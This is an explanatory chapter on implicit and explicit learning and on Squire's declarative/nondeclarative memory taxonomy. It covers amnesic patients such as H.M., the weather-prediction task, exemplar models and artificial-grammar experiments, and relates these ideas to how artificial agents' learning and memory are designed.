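# Implicit and explicit learning, declarative and nondeclarative memory, and their use in designing artificial agents

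## What implicit learning and nondeclarative memory mean

Native English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", but few can state the rule of adjective order they follow. They picked it up as small children from the speech around them. Psychologists call this implicit learning, which changes performance even though learners cannot report what they have learned. Explicit learning produces knowledge that the learner can report, such as a memorised list of irregular verbs, and it often involves deliberately testing hypotheses. Psychologists still dispute whether any human learning is truly implicit.

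A second pair of terms classifies memories as declarative or nondeclarative. Declarative memory holds facts (semantic memory) and events (episodic memory) that a person can consciously recall. Nondeclarative memory is the neuroscientist Larry Squire's term for skills, habits and other kinds of memory that show only in what a person does. Builders of artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, have cited both distinctions as reasons to give a machine separate learning mechanisms or separate memory stores. How good those reasons are depends on what the terms mean, and each term has several meanings.

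### Two distinctions that overlap

The implicit/explicit distinction concerns how someone acquires knowledge and whether they are aware of it. Experimenters distinguish the two by asking the learner. The declarative/nondeclarative distinction concerns kinds of long-term memory, which Squire distinguishes by the brain structures they depend on. Unlike nondeclarative memory, declarative memory depends on the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of each temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus.

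The neuroscientist Paul Reber (2013), in *The neural basis of implicit learning and memory*, describes implicit learning and nondeclarative memory as overlapping "largely but not perfectly". He points out that both are defined by what they lack, which is awareness for implicit learning and dependence on the medial temporal lobe for nondeclarative memory. An absence is hard to prove, since learners who report nothing may have been asked the wrong question. Defining learning by an absence also doesn't explain how it works.

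The implicit/explicit and declarative/nondeclarative distinctions do not always match. Damage to the medial temporal lobe impairs some learning that people cannot report, which makes that learning implicit by one criterion and declarative by the other. Explicit learning can also lead to a nondeclarative skill, as when a learner driver starts from spoken instructions and a year later changes gear without thinking.

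Squire disputes the first kind of mismatch. In an autobiographical chapter, Squire (2020) maintains that awareness is a key feature of declarative memory, so success on a task that needs the medial temporal lobe reflects conscious knowledge. Critics replied that people seem able to learn some of these tasks without awareness, and many preferred the view that the nature of the task determines which brain system is used. Squire's group tested these proposals experimentally and reports that the results always favoured its own view. Reber gives more weight to the cases that don't fit, and suggests that implicit learning can also operate on representations formed by the medial temporal lobe. Keeping the two vocabularies separate leaves that question open, which matters for machines because their memory can't be classified by whether it depends on a medial temporal lobe.

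### Squire's taxonomy

The taxonomy covers long-term memory but not working memory. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* (Sridhar, Khamaj and Asthana, 2023) describes working memory as a temporary store whose contents a person can manipulate while reasoning or following a sentence. *Memory systems of the brain* (Squire, 2004) recounts how researchers moved from a simple two-part division of long-term memory to several separate systems, each with its own biology. Squire draws these systems as a tree with two main branches.

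| Branch | Example | Main brain structures |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative: facts | Knowing that Paris is the capital of France | Medial temporal lobe |
| Declarative: events | Recalling last night's dinner | Medial temporal lobe |
| Nondeclarative: skills and habits | Reading mirror-reversed print; turning towards an old workplace out of routine | Striatum, a structure deep beneath the cortex |
| Nondeclarative: priming | Completing "MOT__" as "motel" after meeting that word in an earlier list | Neocortex, the brain's outer sheet |
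| Nondeclarative: classical conditioning | Blinking at a tone that usually precedes a puff of air; fearing a sound that has come before a shock | Cerebellum for the blink, amygdala for the fear |
| Nonassociative learning (nondeclarative) | Ceasing to notice a ticking clock (habituation); startling more easily after a fright (sensitization) | Reflex pathways |

Procedural memory, or memory for how to do something, is the branch of nondeclarative memory that covers only skills and habits. AI writers often use "procedural" for all nondeclarative memory, which hides the difference between a practised skill and a conditioned response such as a blink.

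The right-hand column simplifies how the brain organizes memory. *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* (Divjak, Milin and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that regions once assigned to one kind of memory also take part in others. The prefrontal cortex contributes to priming and conditioning as well as to declarative memories. The paper also reports an experiment that bears on the adjective-order example. Native speakers of Polish judged whether sentences were grammatical, either with full attention or while holding a string of digits in mind. Divided attention hampers access to declarative memory but not to procedural memory, so a drop in performance points to declarative knowledge. Vocabulary and grammar differed, but along a gradient, with some grammatical phenomena behaving more like vocabulary than others did. Even a native language, then, does not rely on nondeclarative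 memory alone.

Reber objects to the structure of the taxonomy. Declarative memory is a system in a strong sense, because damage to one region impairs a whole family of abilities. If nondeclarative memory were also a system, some other injury should abolish every form of it and spare declarative memory. The two injuries would then form a double dissociation, in which one group of patients fails task A but not task B and another fails B but not A. Reber writes that nobody has ever observed this for implicit memory as a whole. He proposes that implicit learning is a general property of neural circuits, which adjust wherever perception or action repeats. Squire's label is consistent with this proposal, since the things grouped under an umbrella term need not share a mechanism, but an engineer who adds "the implicit module" to an agent assumes more unity than either Reber or Squire claims.

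### From "knowing how" to "nondeclarative"

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated "knowing how" from "knowing that" in the 1940s. He was attacking the idea that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some truth and then applies it. Considering a truth can itself be done well or badly, and if doing it well required first considering a further truth, nobody would ever begin. Ryle concluded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* puts it, that knowing how is "logically prior" to knowing that. He was describing what intelligence consists in, not how the brain stores knowledge, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* treats the procedural/declarative distinction as overlapping with Ryle's but separate from it.

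The words "procedural" and "declarative" came into use in artificial intelligence between 1969 and 1975, in a dispute about how a programmer should write knowledge into a machine. Take the knowledge that all humans are mortal. The programmer can store it as a general statement,

∀x (Human(x) → Mortal(x)),

which reads "for every x, if x is human then x is mortal", and leave a general reasoning program to look it up and draw conclusions. Or the programmer can write a special routine that marks each new human in the database as mortal and contains no such statement anywhere.

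The computer scientist Terry Winograd had built a program, SHRDLU, that moved simulated toy blocks and conversed about them in English. It stored some knowledge as statements, such as that one block supports another, and some as routines. The routine for clearing the top of a block checked whether anything rested on it, removed whatever it found, checked again, and recorded the block as clear once nothing remained. Routines ran fast because the program didn't have to search for relevant facts, but they did only what the programmer had planned, and changing one could disrupt others. Statements were easy to add one at a time and served many purposes, but programs that reasoned from them slowed so badly as facts accumulated that they usually worked with fewer than a hundred.

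Writers still disagree about what this dispute implied about knowledge. The philosopher Jason Stanley argued in 2011 that it concerned only two ways for a computer to derive the same truths. *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), a blog post that revisits Winograd's 1975 paper, objects that a routine may end in an action, such as stacking blocks, which is neither true nor false. The objection is fair for block-stacking, but Stanley's reading fits the mortality example, where both formats yield the same conclusion.

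Psychology took this vocabulary from AI, according to Squire. Around 1980, he and a graduate student, Neal Cohen, found that patients with severe amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed words at a normal rate, which reminded them of Ryle. Cohen then consulted the cognitive scientist David Rumelhart, also at the University of California, San Diego, and came back with the AI terms. Squire recalls that the distinction seemed to have had little influence in AI, where people considered the two formats equally useful for representing information. To Squire and Cohen, it "seemed exactly right" as a description of how the brain organises memory. This account relies on Squire's recollection four decades later, but the dates fit. The psychologist John Anderson had also brought the distinction into models of human thinking by 1976.

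Psychology borrowed the terms "declarative" and "procedural" from AI but changed their meaning. In AI, the same piece of knowledge could take either form, and the programmer chose which. Cohen and Squire used the terms for two kinds of memory, with declarative memory available to conscious recollection and lost in amnesia, and procedural memory embedded in performance and spared. When later AI researchers cite psychology to justify separate declarative and procedural stores, they are partly reusing their own field's terms, with an added claim about consciousness and brain damage.

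"Procedural" soon proved too narrow. During the 1980s researchers found that amnesia also spared priming and classical conditioning, and neither is a skill. In 1988 Squire and his colleague Stuart Zola-Morgan therefore replaced the term with "nondeclarative". The wider category explained why experimenters had for years seen little sign of amnesia in monkeys and rats with lesions like those of amnesic patients. Some of the experimenters' tests could be mastered using only nondeclarative memory.

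The vocabulary has since returned to philosophy. De Brigard (2019) describes how some philosophers now use Squire's scheme to argue that know-that and know-how are different in nature. They reason that know-that depends only on declarative memory and know-how only on procedural memory, and that these are different neural systems. The argument relies mainly on the assumption that each kind of knowledge uses only one kind of memory, and real skills do not support that assumption. Driving in a strange city, for example, draws on remembered facts as well as trained movements.

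### Four properties under one label

"Declarative" has come to suggest knowledge that people can report, acquire quickly, hold as statements and apply in new situations. "Nondeclarative" suggests the opposite of each. In human memory the four properties tend to occur together, which is why one word can stand for them all, but none of them logically requires the others.

**Reportability** is whether learners can say what they know. It is the property closest to the implicit/explicit distinction. It is also the hardest to measure, because learners' answers depend on how the experimenter asks.

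**Speed of acquisition** differs between the two kinds of memory. A person can learn a fact by hearing it once, but a skill can take weeks to build. Zola-Morgan and Squire found this contrast in monkeys with large medial temporal lobe lesions. These monkeys did as well as healthy ones at learning to tell apart two similar flat patterns, which took as many as 300 trials. They did badly at telling apart two distinct solid objects, which healthy monkeys can learn in about ten trials. According to Divjak and colleagues, retrieval from declarative memory is slow, controlled and fallible, whereas nondeclarative memory forms slowly but is then quick, automatic and reliable in use. Priming is an exception to this slow formation, since a single exposure to a word can produce it.

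**Format** is whether knowledge exists as a statement that other processes can consult or only inside the process that uses it. The AI dispute was about this property. A statement can be true or false, and EncycloReader's article on amnesia treats this as a mark of declarative memory, which models the outside world. Format does not determine reportability. SHRDLU's know-how consisted of routines rather than statements, yet the program could answer a series of "why did you do that?" questions because it kept a record of the goals it had pursued.

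Knowledge is **flexible** if a person can still use it when the question or setting changes. After months of drilling, one amnesic patient could sometimes complete "MEDICINE cured ___" with "HICCUPS", but he almost never could when the experimenters replaced "cured" with "relieved". The substitution made little difference to healthy people. But healthy people also have rigid knowledge, some of which they can report. For example, most adults can recite the alphabet, but many have to run through part of it to say which letter comes before Q.

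Readers can judge each human or artificial case in later chapters on these four properties separately. A design may copy one of them from human memory and lack the others.

### Machine-learning terms

Most of the artificial systems discussed here are neural networks. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a **weight**, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. Together, the weights determine what the network outputs for any input. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights.

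Training sets the weights by **error-driven weight change**. The training program compares the network's output with the desired one, works out how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols,

new w = w − η × (∂E/∂w),

where w is a weight, E the error, ∂E/∂w the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η (eta) a small number called the learning rate. Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5, receives the input 2 and so outputs 1.0, while the correct answer is 1.6. If E is half the squared difference and η is 0.1, one step raises the weight to 0.62 and the output to 1.24. Repeating the step brings the output closer still. Learning that alters the weights in this way goes by the name in-weight learning.

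A language model's **context window** is the text it can process at one time, including the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents supplied. Examples in the window can change the model's answers immediately without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. The effect ends when the examples leave the window, unless another program saves them and puts them back.

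In **reinforcement learning** nobody supplies correct answers. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Many methods keep an estimate of the value of each action and correct it after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. With α at 0.1, an action valued at 0.2 that earns a reward of 1 rises to 0.28. Fuller versions also count the rewards that the agent expects later on.

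Psychologists noticed early that weight change resembles nondeclarative memory. Reber notes that models published from 1991 onwards reproduced some forms of implicit learning through small changes spread across a whole network. This supports a likeness in speed and format, but reportability and flexibility must be tested separately in both people and machines.

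## Patients who learn skills they cannot remember learning

The evidence for Squire's taxonomy comes mainly from people with amnesia, above all from a man whom researchers called H.M. In 1953, when H.M. was 27 and epilepsy had left him unable to work, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes to control the seizures. The seizures became much rarer, but H.M. now forgot daily events nearly as fast as they happened (Squire, 2009, *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*).

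*Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that his IQ was 118 in 1962, up from 104 before the operation, but his score on a matching memory scale was 64, far below normal. He could hold the number 584 in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it, but forgot it once his attention shifted. The operation had spared his working memory and reasoning but damaged his ability to form new long-term memories of facts and events.

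### Mirror drawing and mirror reading

The psychologist Brenda Milner wanted to know whether long practice could teach H.M. things he could not learn from a single exposure. She recalls in a memoir for the Society for Neuroscience that she spent three days giving him two tasks. One was a maze with 28 choice points, which he traced with a stylus. He never learned it, because he had forgotten the beginning by the time he reached the end.

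In the other task, H.M. had to draw a line around a five-pointed star, between two printed outlines, while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. Most people at first push the pencil the wrong way at each point, then gradually improve. H.M. improved along a typical learning curve over 30 trials, but at the end he had no idea that he had done the task before.

Milner reported no results from healthy people for comparison, so her experiment showed that H.M. could learn mirror drawing but not whether he learned it as well as they would. He retained the skill for nearly a year. In later tests of other motor skills, he started worse than healthy volunteers but kept improving over several days. His movements were generally slow, probably because an epilepsy drug had damaged his cerebellum.

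Larger samples have removed most of the doubt. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients and 66 healthy people on rotor pursuit, which requires keeping a stylus on a moving target. All 28 patients learned it normally. One patient they studied, Boswell, had among the most severe impairments of declarative learning on record, yet he acquired and retained motor skills as well as matched controls did.

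For a time, researchers treated motor skill as the only kind of learning that amnesia spared. That changed when Cohen and Squire found that amnesic patients could learn to read mirror-reversed words, a perceptual rather than a motor skill, and retain the ability for at least three months.

H.M.'s maze results show that one task can involve both kinds of learning. As he practised a maze by touch, he got through it faster and faster, but his errors did not decrease, because avoiding them required remembering the turns.

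### The weather-prediction task

A patient may fail one test and pass another simply because the failed test is harder, so this pattern does not prove that two memory systems exist. The weather-prediction task became famous because it seemed to answer this objection. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* (Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex, 2022) describes the standard version. On each trial, a participant sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, in one of 14 combinations, predicts rain or sunshine, and then learns the outcome. One card goes with rain 75 percent of the time and another with sunshine 75 percent of the time. The other two are weaker guides, at 57 percent each. Any card can mislead on a given trial, so remembering a single trial helps little. Healthy people typically improve from chance (50 percent correct) to 70 or 80 percent.

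In *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996) gave this task to amnesic patients and to people with Parkinson's disease without dementia. Parkinson's disease disrupts the striatum, which the taxonomy links with skills and habits. The experimenters also tested what each group remembered about the training session. The amnesic patients had trouble remembering the session, while the patients with Parkinson's disease had trouble learning the task.

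| Group | Predicting the weather | Remembering the session |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesic patients | Normal | Severely impaired |
| Parkinson's patients | Failed to learn | Normal |

A single memory store that varies only in strength cannot explain both rows of the table. It could explain the amnesic patients' results if answering questions about the session requires a stronger memory than predicting the weather does. A person with weak memories would then predict fairly well and still fail the questions. But anyone whose memory was too weak for the weather task should also fail the questions, and the Parkinson's patients failed the weather task but answered the questions normally.

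This inference is sound, but it does not by itself show that there are two memory systems. It shows that the tests depend on partly different abilities, which need not both be kinds of memory. Milner and colleagues had earlier found a double dissociation in which one of the tests, card sorting, does not measure a second memory store. A patient who had lost the front of both frontal lobes kept sorting cards by rules that no longer worked, but made only one mistake when picking out 12 faces, seen 90 seconds earlier, from an array of 25. H.M. and two other amnesic patients sorted the cards flexibly but did badly on the faces.

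Parkinson's patients might likewise fail at the weather prediction task because they process feedback poorly. Shohamy (2004) links their learning impairment to the brain's dopamine system, which helps process feedback. The task requires learning from feedback, while answering questions about the session does not. Squire's side holds that learning from feedback is the work of a separate habit system. A critic can reply that feedback is one of several ways to put information into a common store. The results in the table are consistent with both views.

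The first row of the table also needs a qualification, because the amnesic patients kept up with healthy people only at the start. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* notes that they showed no deficit "at least during the first 50 trials", and Shohamy (2009) reports that they fell behind later. Researchers who argue for two memory systems suggest that healthy people begin to memorise combinations of cards as training goes on, which amnesic patients cannot do. Those who argue for a single system explain the difference in another way.

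### One store with weaker memory

*Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* (Nosofsky and Zaki, 1998) starts from another experiment with amnesic patients, by Knowlton and Squire (1993). The patients looked at dot patterns that all belonged to one category. Afterwards they were about as good as healthy people at judging whether new patterns belonged to it, but much worse at recognising patterns they had already seen. Knowlton and Squire took this as evidence that categorising and recognising use different memory systems.

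Nosofsky and Zaki reproduced the result with an exemplar model. The model stores every pattern a person has seen and has no separate record of the category. To judge a new pattern, it compares that pattern with the stored ones. In models of this kind the similarity of two patterns is

similarity = e^(−c × d),

where d is the distance between the patterns, meaning how different they look, and c is memory sensitivity. A high c makes similarity fall steeply with distance, so that only near-identical patterns seem alike. With a low c, different patterns blur together. Nosofsky and Zaki represented amnesia as a lower c and changed nothing about the structure of memory.

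A simplified calculation shows how this can hurt recognition more than categorization. Suppose people choose between two patterns in proportion to how similar each is to a stored pattern. In the recognition test, the old pattern is at distance 0 from its stored copy and an unrelated one is at distance 3. If c is 1, their similarities are 1 and 0.05, and people choose correctly 95 percent of the time. Halving c raises the unrelated pattern's similarity to 0.22, and accuracy drops to 82 percent. In the categorization test, a new member of the category is at distance 2.4 and the unrelated pattern is at distance 3. Halving c lowers accuracy from 65 to 57 percent. Recognition loses about 13 points and categorization about 7, and an experimenter with few patients could easily miss the smaller loss.

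Nosofsky and Zaki also tested the idea on healthy people by varying the delay between study and test. Longer delays weakened memory, and the results closely matched the pattern Knowlton and Squire had found in amnesic and healthy participants. Nosofsky and Zaki's participants all had intact brains, so none had lost one memory system while keeping another. The model also accounted for the difference between early and late learning in probabilistic classification tasks, which include weather prediction.

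The single-store model seemed unable to explain the patient E.P., who categorized dot patterns almost normally but recognized old ones no better than chance. If a single store held too little to support any recognition, it is hard to see how categorization could draw on it. *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* (Palmeri and Flanery, 1999) proposed that people can learn the category during the test itself. The category members resemble one another and the other patterns don't, so an attentive person can work out which ones belong together. Healthy people with no prior training categorized the patterns accurately. E.P.'s score may therefore reflect intact working memory during the test, in which case it is not evidence of any long-term learning.

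Annette Kinder and David Shanks made a similar case with a neural network that used one set of weights for all the tests. They represented amnesia by lowering the learning rate, η in the weight-change equation introduced earlier. In the earlier example, with one weight and η at 0.1, each step closed 40 percent of the gap between the network's output and the right answer. With η at 0.02, each step closes only 8 percent, so one exposure leaves little trace. After 50 exposures to the same example, though, the network has closed more than 98 percent of the gap. A person with such a network would forget single events but could still learn a pattern that many trials share, without a second system.

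It is doubtful that amnesia lowers the learning rate. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* (2012) points out that a learning rate that is either too high or too low can impair performance in complex tasks, so a model that fits patients' scores on those tasks well does not show which problem they have. The paper's experiment measured the rate more directly and found that amnesic patients learned quickly. This is evidence against Kinder and Shanks's explanation, but not against every model with a single memory store.

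### How people solve the weather task

Researchers first assumed that people doing the weather task gradually absorb the probabilities of all four cards and combine them without being aware of it. Later researchers checked this by comparing each person's answers with those that various strategies would produce. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues describe one such analysis of 60 people, which used four strategies that participants had reported. Most people's answers did not fit the strategy that combined all the cards. During the first 100 trials, the majority seemed to have learned only what each card meant when it appeared alone.

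Such shortcuts work well. In Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues' version, four cartoon sea animals predict sun or snow, and on 93 of the 100 trials one answer is better than the other. Each shortcut's score can be calculated from the published trial counts. Someone who learned what each animal predicts when it appears alone, and guessed whenever two or three appeared, would average about 65 percent correct. Someone who watched only the animal that best predicted snow, choosing "snow" when it was there and "sun" when it wasn't, would get 83 of the 93 right, or 89 percent. A person can therefore score well by following one simple rule that anybody could put into words.

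Most of the 22 young adults in this experiment relied mainly on the two strongest cues and considered the weaker ones second. When both strong cues appeared and pointed to opposite outcomes, the weaker cues did not affect their choices, although someone who combined all the probabilities would have used them. This undermines the original account of how healthy people do the task. It does not prove that the participants knew what they were doing, because in the earlier analysis the strategy people reported often differed from the one that best fitted their answers.

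Research on ageing and Parkinson's disease adds to the doubt. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that healthy older adults also did badly on weather prediction, and concluded that the task depends on explicit processes. Price's second task required participants to combine features in a way that is hard to put into words, and only the Parkinson's patients did badly on it. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* argues that weather prediction is not implicit in children either. If the task is largely explicit in healthy people, Parkinson's patients could fail it because they have trouble testing hypotheses rather than because they have lost habit learning.

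### The case for more than one system

Advocates of multiple systems have answers to much of this. *Journey to the Center of the Category* (2001) returned to the dot patterns and proposed that people categorise a pattern by comparing it with a prototype, an average of the category, but recognise patterns by memorising individual examples. On this account, amnesia weakens memory for individual examples but does not affect the prototype, as the traditional interpretation requires. Both this model and the exemplar model fit the broad result, so choosing between them depends on finer details of the scores.

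Li, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, tried to separate the systems in healthy people. Participants either guessed the outcome and received feedback, or saw the cards and the outcome together without guessing. Shortening each training trial from 7 seconds to 3 reduced explicit knowledge in both versions of the task, but accuracy fell only in the version without guessing. If people had also relied on explicit knowledge in the feedback version, losing some of it should have reduced their accuracy there too. The experiment is good evidence that some learning from feedback does not need explicit knowledge, but it doesn't establish which part of the brain is responsible.

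*Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease* (Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues, 1996) reports that people with Huntington's disease, which damages the striatum, were impaired on weather prediction but could learn an artificial grammar, which amnesic patients also learn normally. So even if nondeclarative memory is real, it is not one ability. Not all category tasks are nondeclarative, either. In *Memory Processes in Classification Learning*, amnesic patients sorted dot patterns normally but were severely impaired at learning to tell apart the paintings of three Italian Renaissance artists.

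The dissociations therefore differ in strength. The best supported is between skill learning and memory for the practice sessions, which holds in large groups of patients and in both motor and perceptual tasks. A lower learning rate could explain why a patient learns skills slowly, but it less easily explains patients who learn them at a normal rate and remember almost nothing about the sessions. Reber also finds a common store hard to reconcile with amnesia that spares implicit learning. He warns that normal learning after medial temporal damage shows only that the learning does not need the damaged region, not where it takes place. The dot-pattern result is weaker, since a single memory store or learning during the test could produce it. Weather prediction is weaker still as a measure of habit, because healthy people can do well by following simple rules.

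### Learning object pairs over many weeks

A cleaner test of habit learning needs a task with no rule to discover and patients who cannot memorise the answers. Experiments on monkeys with medial temporal lesions had long come close to this. The monkeys could gradually learn which object in each of several pairs hid a reward, and in monkeys this learning depends on the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. People usually learn such pairs quickly by memorising them. *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task* (Hood, Postle and Corkin, 1999) tested H.M. and another severely amnesic patient. Neither learned the pairs as monkeys do, which raised doubts about whether humans have a comparable habit system.

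In 2005 Squire's laboratory tried again with much more practice, testing E.P. and a second patient, G.P., whose damage extended further back than H.M.'s and whose amnesia was even more severe. Each had to learn eight pairs of objects, in which one object was always correct. Over many weeks both men learned to choose correctly, although at the start of each session neither could describe the task, the instructions or the objects. Palmeri and Flanery's objection about E.P.'s dot patterns does not apply here, because an object's appearance does not indicate whether it is correct, so the men could only have learned this from earlier trials.

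The experimenters then put all 16 objects out together and asked the patients to sort the correct ones from the others, and their performance collapsed. Someone who knows as a fact that the red cup is correct can use that fact in either test. The two patients seem to have acquired a tendency to pick a particular object when it appeared in its usual pair, which would not help them sort the objects. A single weak memory store might explain why they needed so many weeks to learn, but it does not so easily explain why choices that had become accurate should fail when only the arrangement changed. A defender of the single-store view could still argue that any memory is harder to use when the usual cues are missing.

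This learning had at least three of the four properties often associated with the word "nondeclarative": the patients could not report it, it came slowly, and it was inflexible. The experiment tested only two patients, both with extensive brain damage, so it cannot establish that habits are equally rigid in everyone. A healthy person who practised the same pairs would form a habit but would also remember the objects, and could sort them from memory without using the habit.

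## Learning an artificial grammar without being able to state it

Healthy people can also learn things that they struggle to put into words. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber published the experiment that gave implicit learning its name. *Implicit Learning*, by the neuroscientist Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, traces the experiment to the question of how children learn grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller had described language with formal grammars so complex that it was hard to see how a child could learn one. One possible answer was that much of grammar is inborn. Arthur Reber, who had met Miller as a graduate student, instead made up a miniature grammar and tested whether adults could learn it from examples.

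### Reber's experiment

A finite-state grammar works like a map of one-way paths. A walker starts at one point, writes down a letter for each path taken, and may stop only at an exit. Here is a small one, invented for illustration:

| At point | Letter to write | Next point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | M | 2 |
| 1 (start) | V | 3 |
| 2 | T | 2 again |
| 2 | V | 3 |
| 3 | X | 4 |
| 4 | R | 2 |
| 4 | none | Exit |

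Going straight through points 1, 2, 3 and 4 produces MVX. Taking the loop at point 2 twice produces MTTVX. Starting with V and going back from point 4 for a second pass produces VXRVX. The string MTXV is illegal because no path out of point 2 is labeled X.

Participants in Reber's experiment memorised legal strings from a grammar of this kind without being told about any rules. The experimenter then told them that the strings had followed rules and asked them to sort new strings into legal and illegal ones. They did better than chance but could not state the rules. Perruchet (2008) notes in *Implicit Learning* that a vast number of later experiments have confirmed this result.

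*Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, 1991) puts the typical score at about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone who knew the answer for 30 strings in every 100 and guessed the other 70 would average 65 percent, so participants need not have learned anything close to the whole grammar.

### Amnesic patients on the same task

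Healthy participants always remember some of the strings they studied, and they might be using those memories when they judge new ones. Amnesic patients remember far fewer. *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (Knowlton, Ramus and Squire, 1992) tested 13 patients and 14 healthy people. The patients judged new strings as accurately as the healthy group did, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. Telling the patients to judge new strings by deliberately comparing them with the old ones made their judgements less accurate than the healthy group's.

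Knowlton and Squire (1996) report a similar experiment in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information*. Eleven patients and 18 healthy people saw 23 strings for three seconds each, wrote each one down from memory, and then repeated the whole set. Five minutes later they judged by "gut feeling" whether 32 new strings were legal. The patients accepted 62.5 percent of the legal strings and 43.8 percent of the illegal ones, and the healthy group accepted 63.5 and 41.5 percent, so the patients were right about 59 percent of the time and the healthy group about 61 percent.

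As with the dot patterns, a single weak memory store could produce normal grammar judgments and poor recognition if judging a string requires less detail than recognizing it. Whether it does depends on what people learn from the strings.

### Rules, examples or fragments

Arthur Reber proposed that people absorb the rules of the grammar while they memorise strings, and later apply them without knowing it. According to two rival accounts, people learn something simpler about the strings, which happens to give the right answer more often than not.

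Brooks proposed a rival account in 1978, in which people store whole strings and accept a new one if it resembles a stored one. This is close to the exemplar model that Nosofsky and Zaki later applied to dot patterns. Vokey and Brooks tested Brooks's account in 1992 by varying resemblance and legality separately. They counted a test string as similar if it differed from some studied string by only one letter. For someone who has studied MTTVX, MTRVX is similar but illegal. Participants accepted similar strings more often than dissimilar ones, whether or not the strings were legal. They also accepted legal strings more often than illegal ones, so resemblance alone could not explain their judgments.

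Two years later Knowlton and Squire found a flaw in this evidence. The similar strings also contained more of the letter groups that had been common in training. When they matched the strings on these letter groups, similarity to a whole string no longer made any difference. Perruchet cites later work that found some influence of single examples, but reports general agreement that they can't be the full explanation.

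The other rival account says that people learn fragments, meaning which pairs and triplets of letters they have seen and how often. Suppose someone has studied only MVX, MTTVX and VXRVX. The pair VX occurred four times in those strings, and every other pair or triplet that occurred did so once. A new string's **chunk strength** is the average of these counts over all the pairs and triplets it contains:

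chunk strength = (sum of the counts) ÷ (number of pairs and triplets).

The legal string MTVX contains the pairs MT, TV and VX, which appear 1, 1 and 4 times in the training strings, and the triplets MTV and TVX, which appear 0 times and 1 time. Its chunk strength is the average of these five counts, 7 ÷ 5, or 1.4.

| New string | Legal? | Counts for pairs, then triplets | Chunk strength |
|---|---|---|---|
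| MTVX | Yes | 1, 1, 4; 0, 1 | 1.4 |
| MTXV | No | 1, 0, 0; 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| TVXR | No | 1, 4, 1; 1, 1 | 1.6 |

A person who accepts strings that look familiar would get the first two right without knowing any rules, but would get the third, TVXR, wrong. TVXR is illegal because no string can start with T or end with R, but all its fragments are familiar, so it scores higher than the legal string. Chunk strength also varies between strings in real experiments. In Knowlton and Squire's materials, the legal string XXVXJ had a chunk strength of 10.4 and the illegal string XXTX only 2.8.

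In *Synthetic grammar learning* (1990), Perruchet and Pacteau tested the fragment account in three experiments. In the first, some participants studied whole strings and others studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. A list of pairs can't reveal any larger structure, yet the two groups judged new strings equally well. The second experiment used illegal strings like TVXR, whose pairs were all valid but in the wrong places. Participants judged these very poorly, though still better than chance, which suggests that they had also learned a little about position. According to Perruchet, other experiments found that people learn the first and last letters of the strings and where certain pairs can occur.

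An earlier argument for rules has a similar weakness. Participants study only a sample of the strings the grammar can produce, so some letter pairs are more common in the sample than in the grammar as a whole. In 1977 Reber and Lewis reported that participants' performance followed the frequencies for the whole grammar, including strings they had never seen. This would be good evidence that they had learned the grammar itself, but in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, Perruchet and colleagues (1992) found the same pattern of correlations in people who had studied only a list of pairs, and traced it to biases in Reber and Lewis's procedure.

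### Whether people are aware of the fragments

People in Reber's experiment could not state the grammar, but they may never have used it. If they judged strings by their fragments, they may have known more than they seemed to. In Perruchet and Pacteau's third experiment, participants' recognition of the letter pairs they had seen was good enough to account for their judgments of whole strings. Dienes and colleagues likewise found that people's assessments of isolated parts of strings were enough to explain how well they classified. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey had shown in 1984 that people could cross out the part of an illegal string that broke the rules.

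Paul Reber and colleagues point out that healthy people naturally form conscious memories of what they study, but might base their judgments on other knowledge. Researchers also disagreed about how to test for awareness, but amnesic patients offer a way to check whether the judgments depend on conscious memories. If they depend on consciously remembered fragments, people who can't remember the fragments should judge badly.

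Knowlton and Squire therefore asked nine of their patients and 12 healthy people to say which pairs and triplets had appeared in the strings they studied. The healthy group got 67.4 percent right and the patients 57.7 percent, only marginally better than guessing. The healthy group's better memory for fragments had given it no clear advantage in the earlier judging task, where the two groups scored 61 and 59 percent. Knowlton and Squire concluded that conscious knowledge of fragments is a by-product.

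A single-store theorist can argue that one faint memory could have produced both of the patients' scores, 57.7 and 59 percent, because they are so close. This does not explain why the healthy group's better memory did not improve their judgments, but the groups are small, and a gain of a few points would be easy to miss.

If patients do use fragments unconsciously, the mechanism may resemble priming. Knowlton and Squire suggested in 1996 that people find familiar fragments easier to read and take this ease as a sign that the string is legal. Huntington's patients succeed at the task, which counts against the 1992 paper's suggestion that it depends on the striatum.

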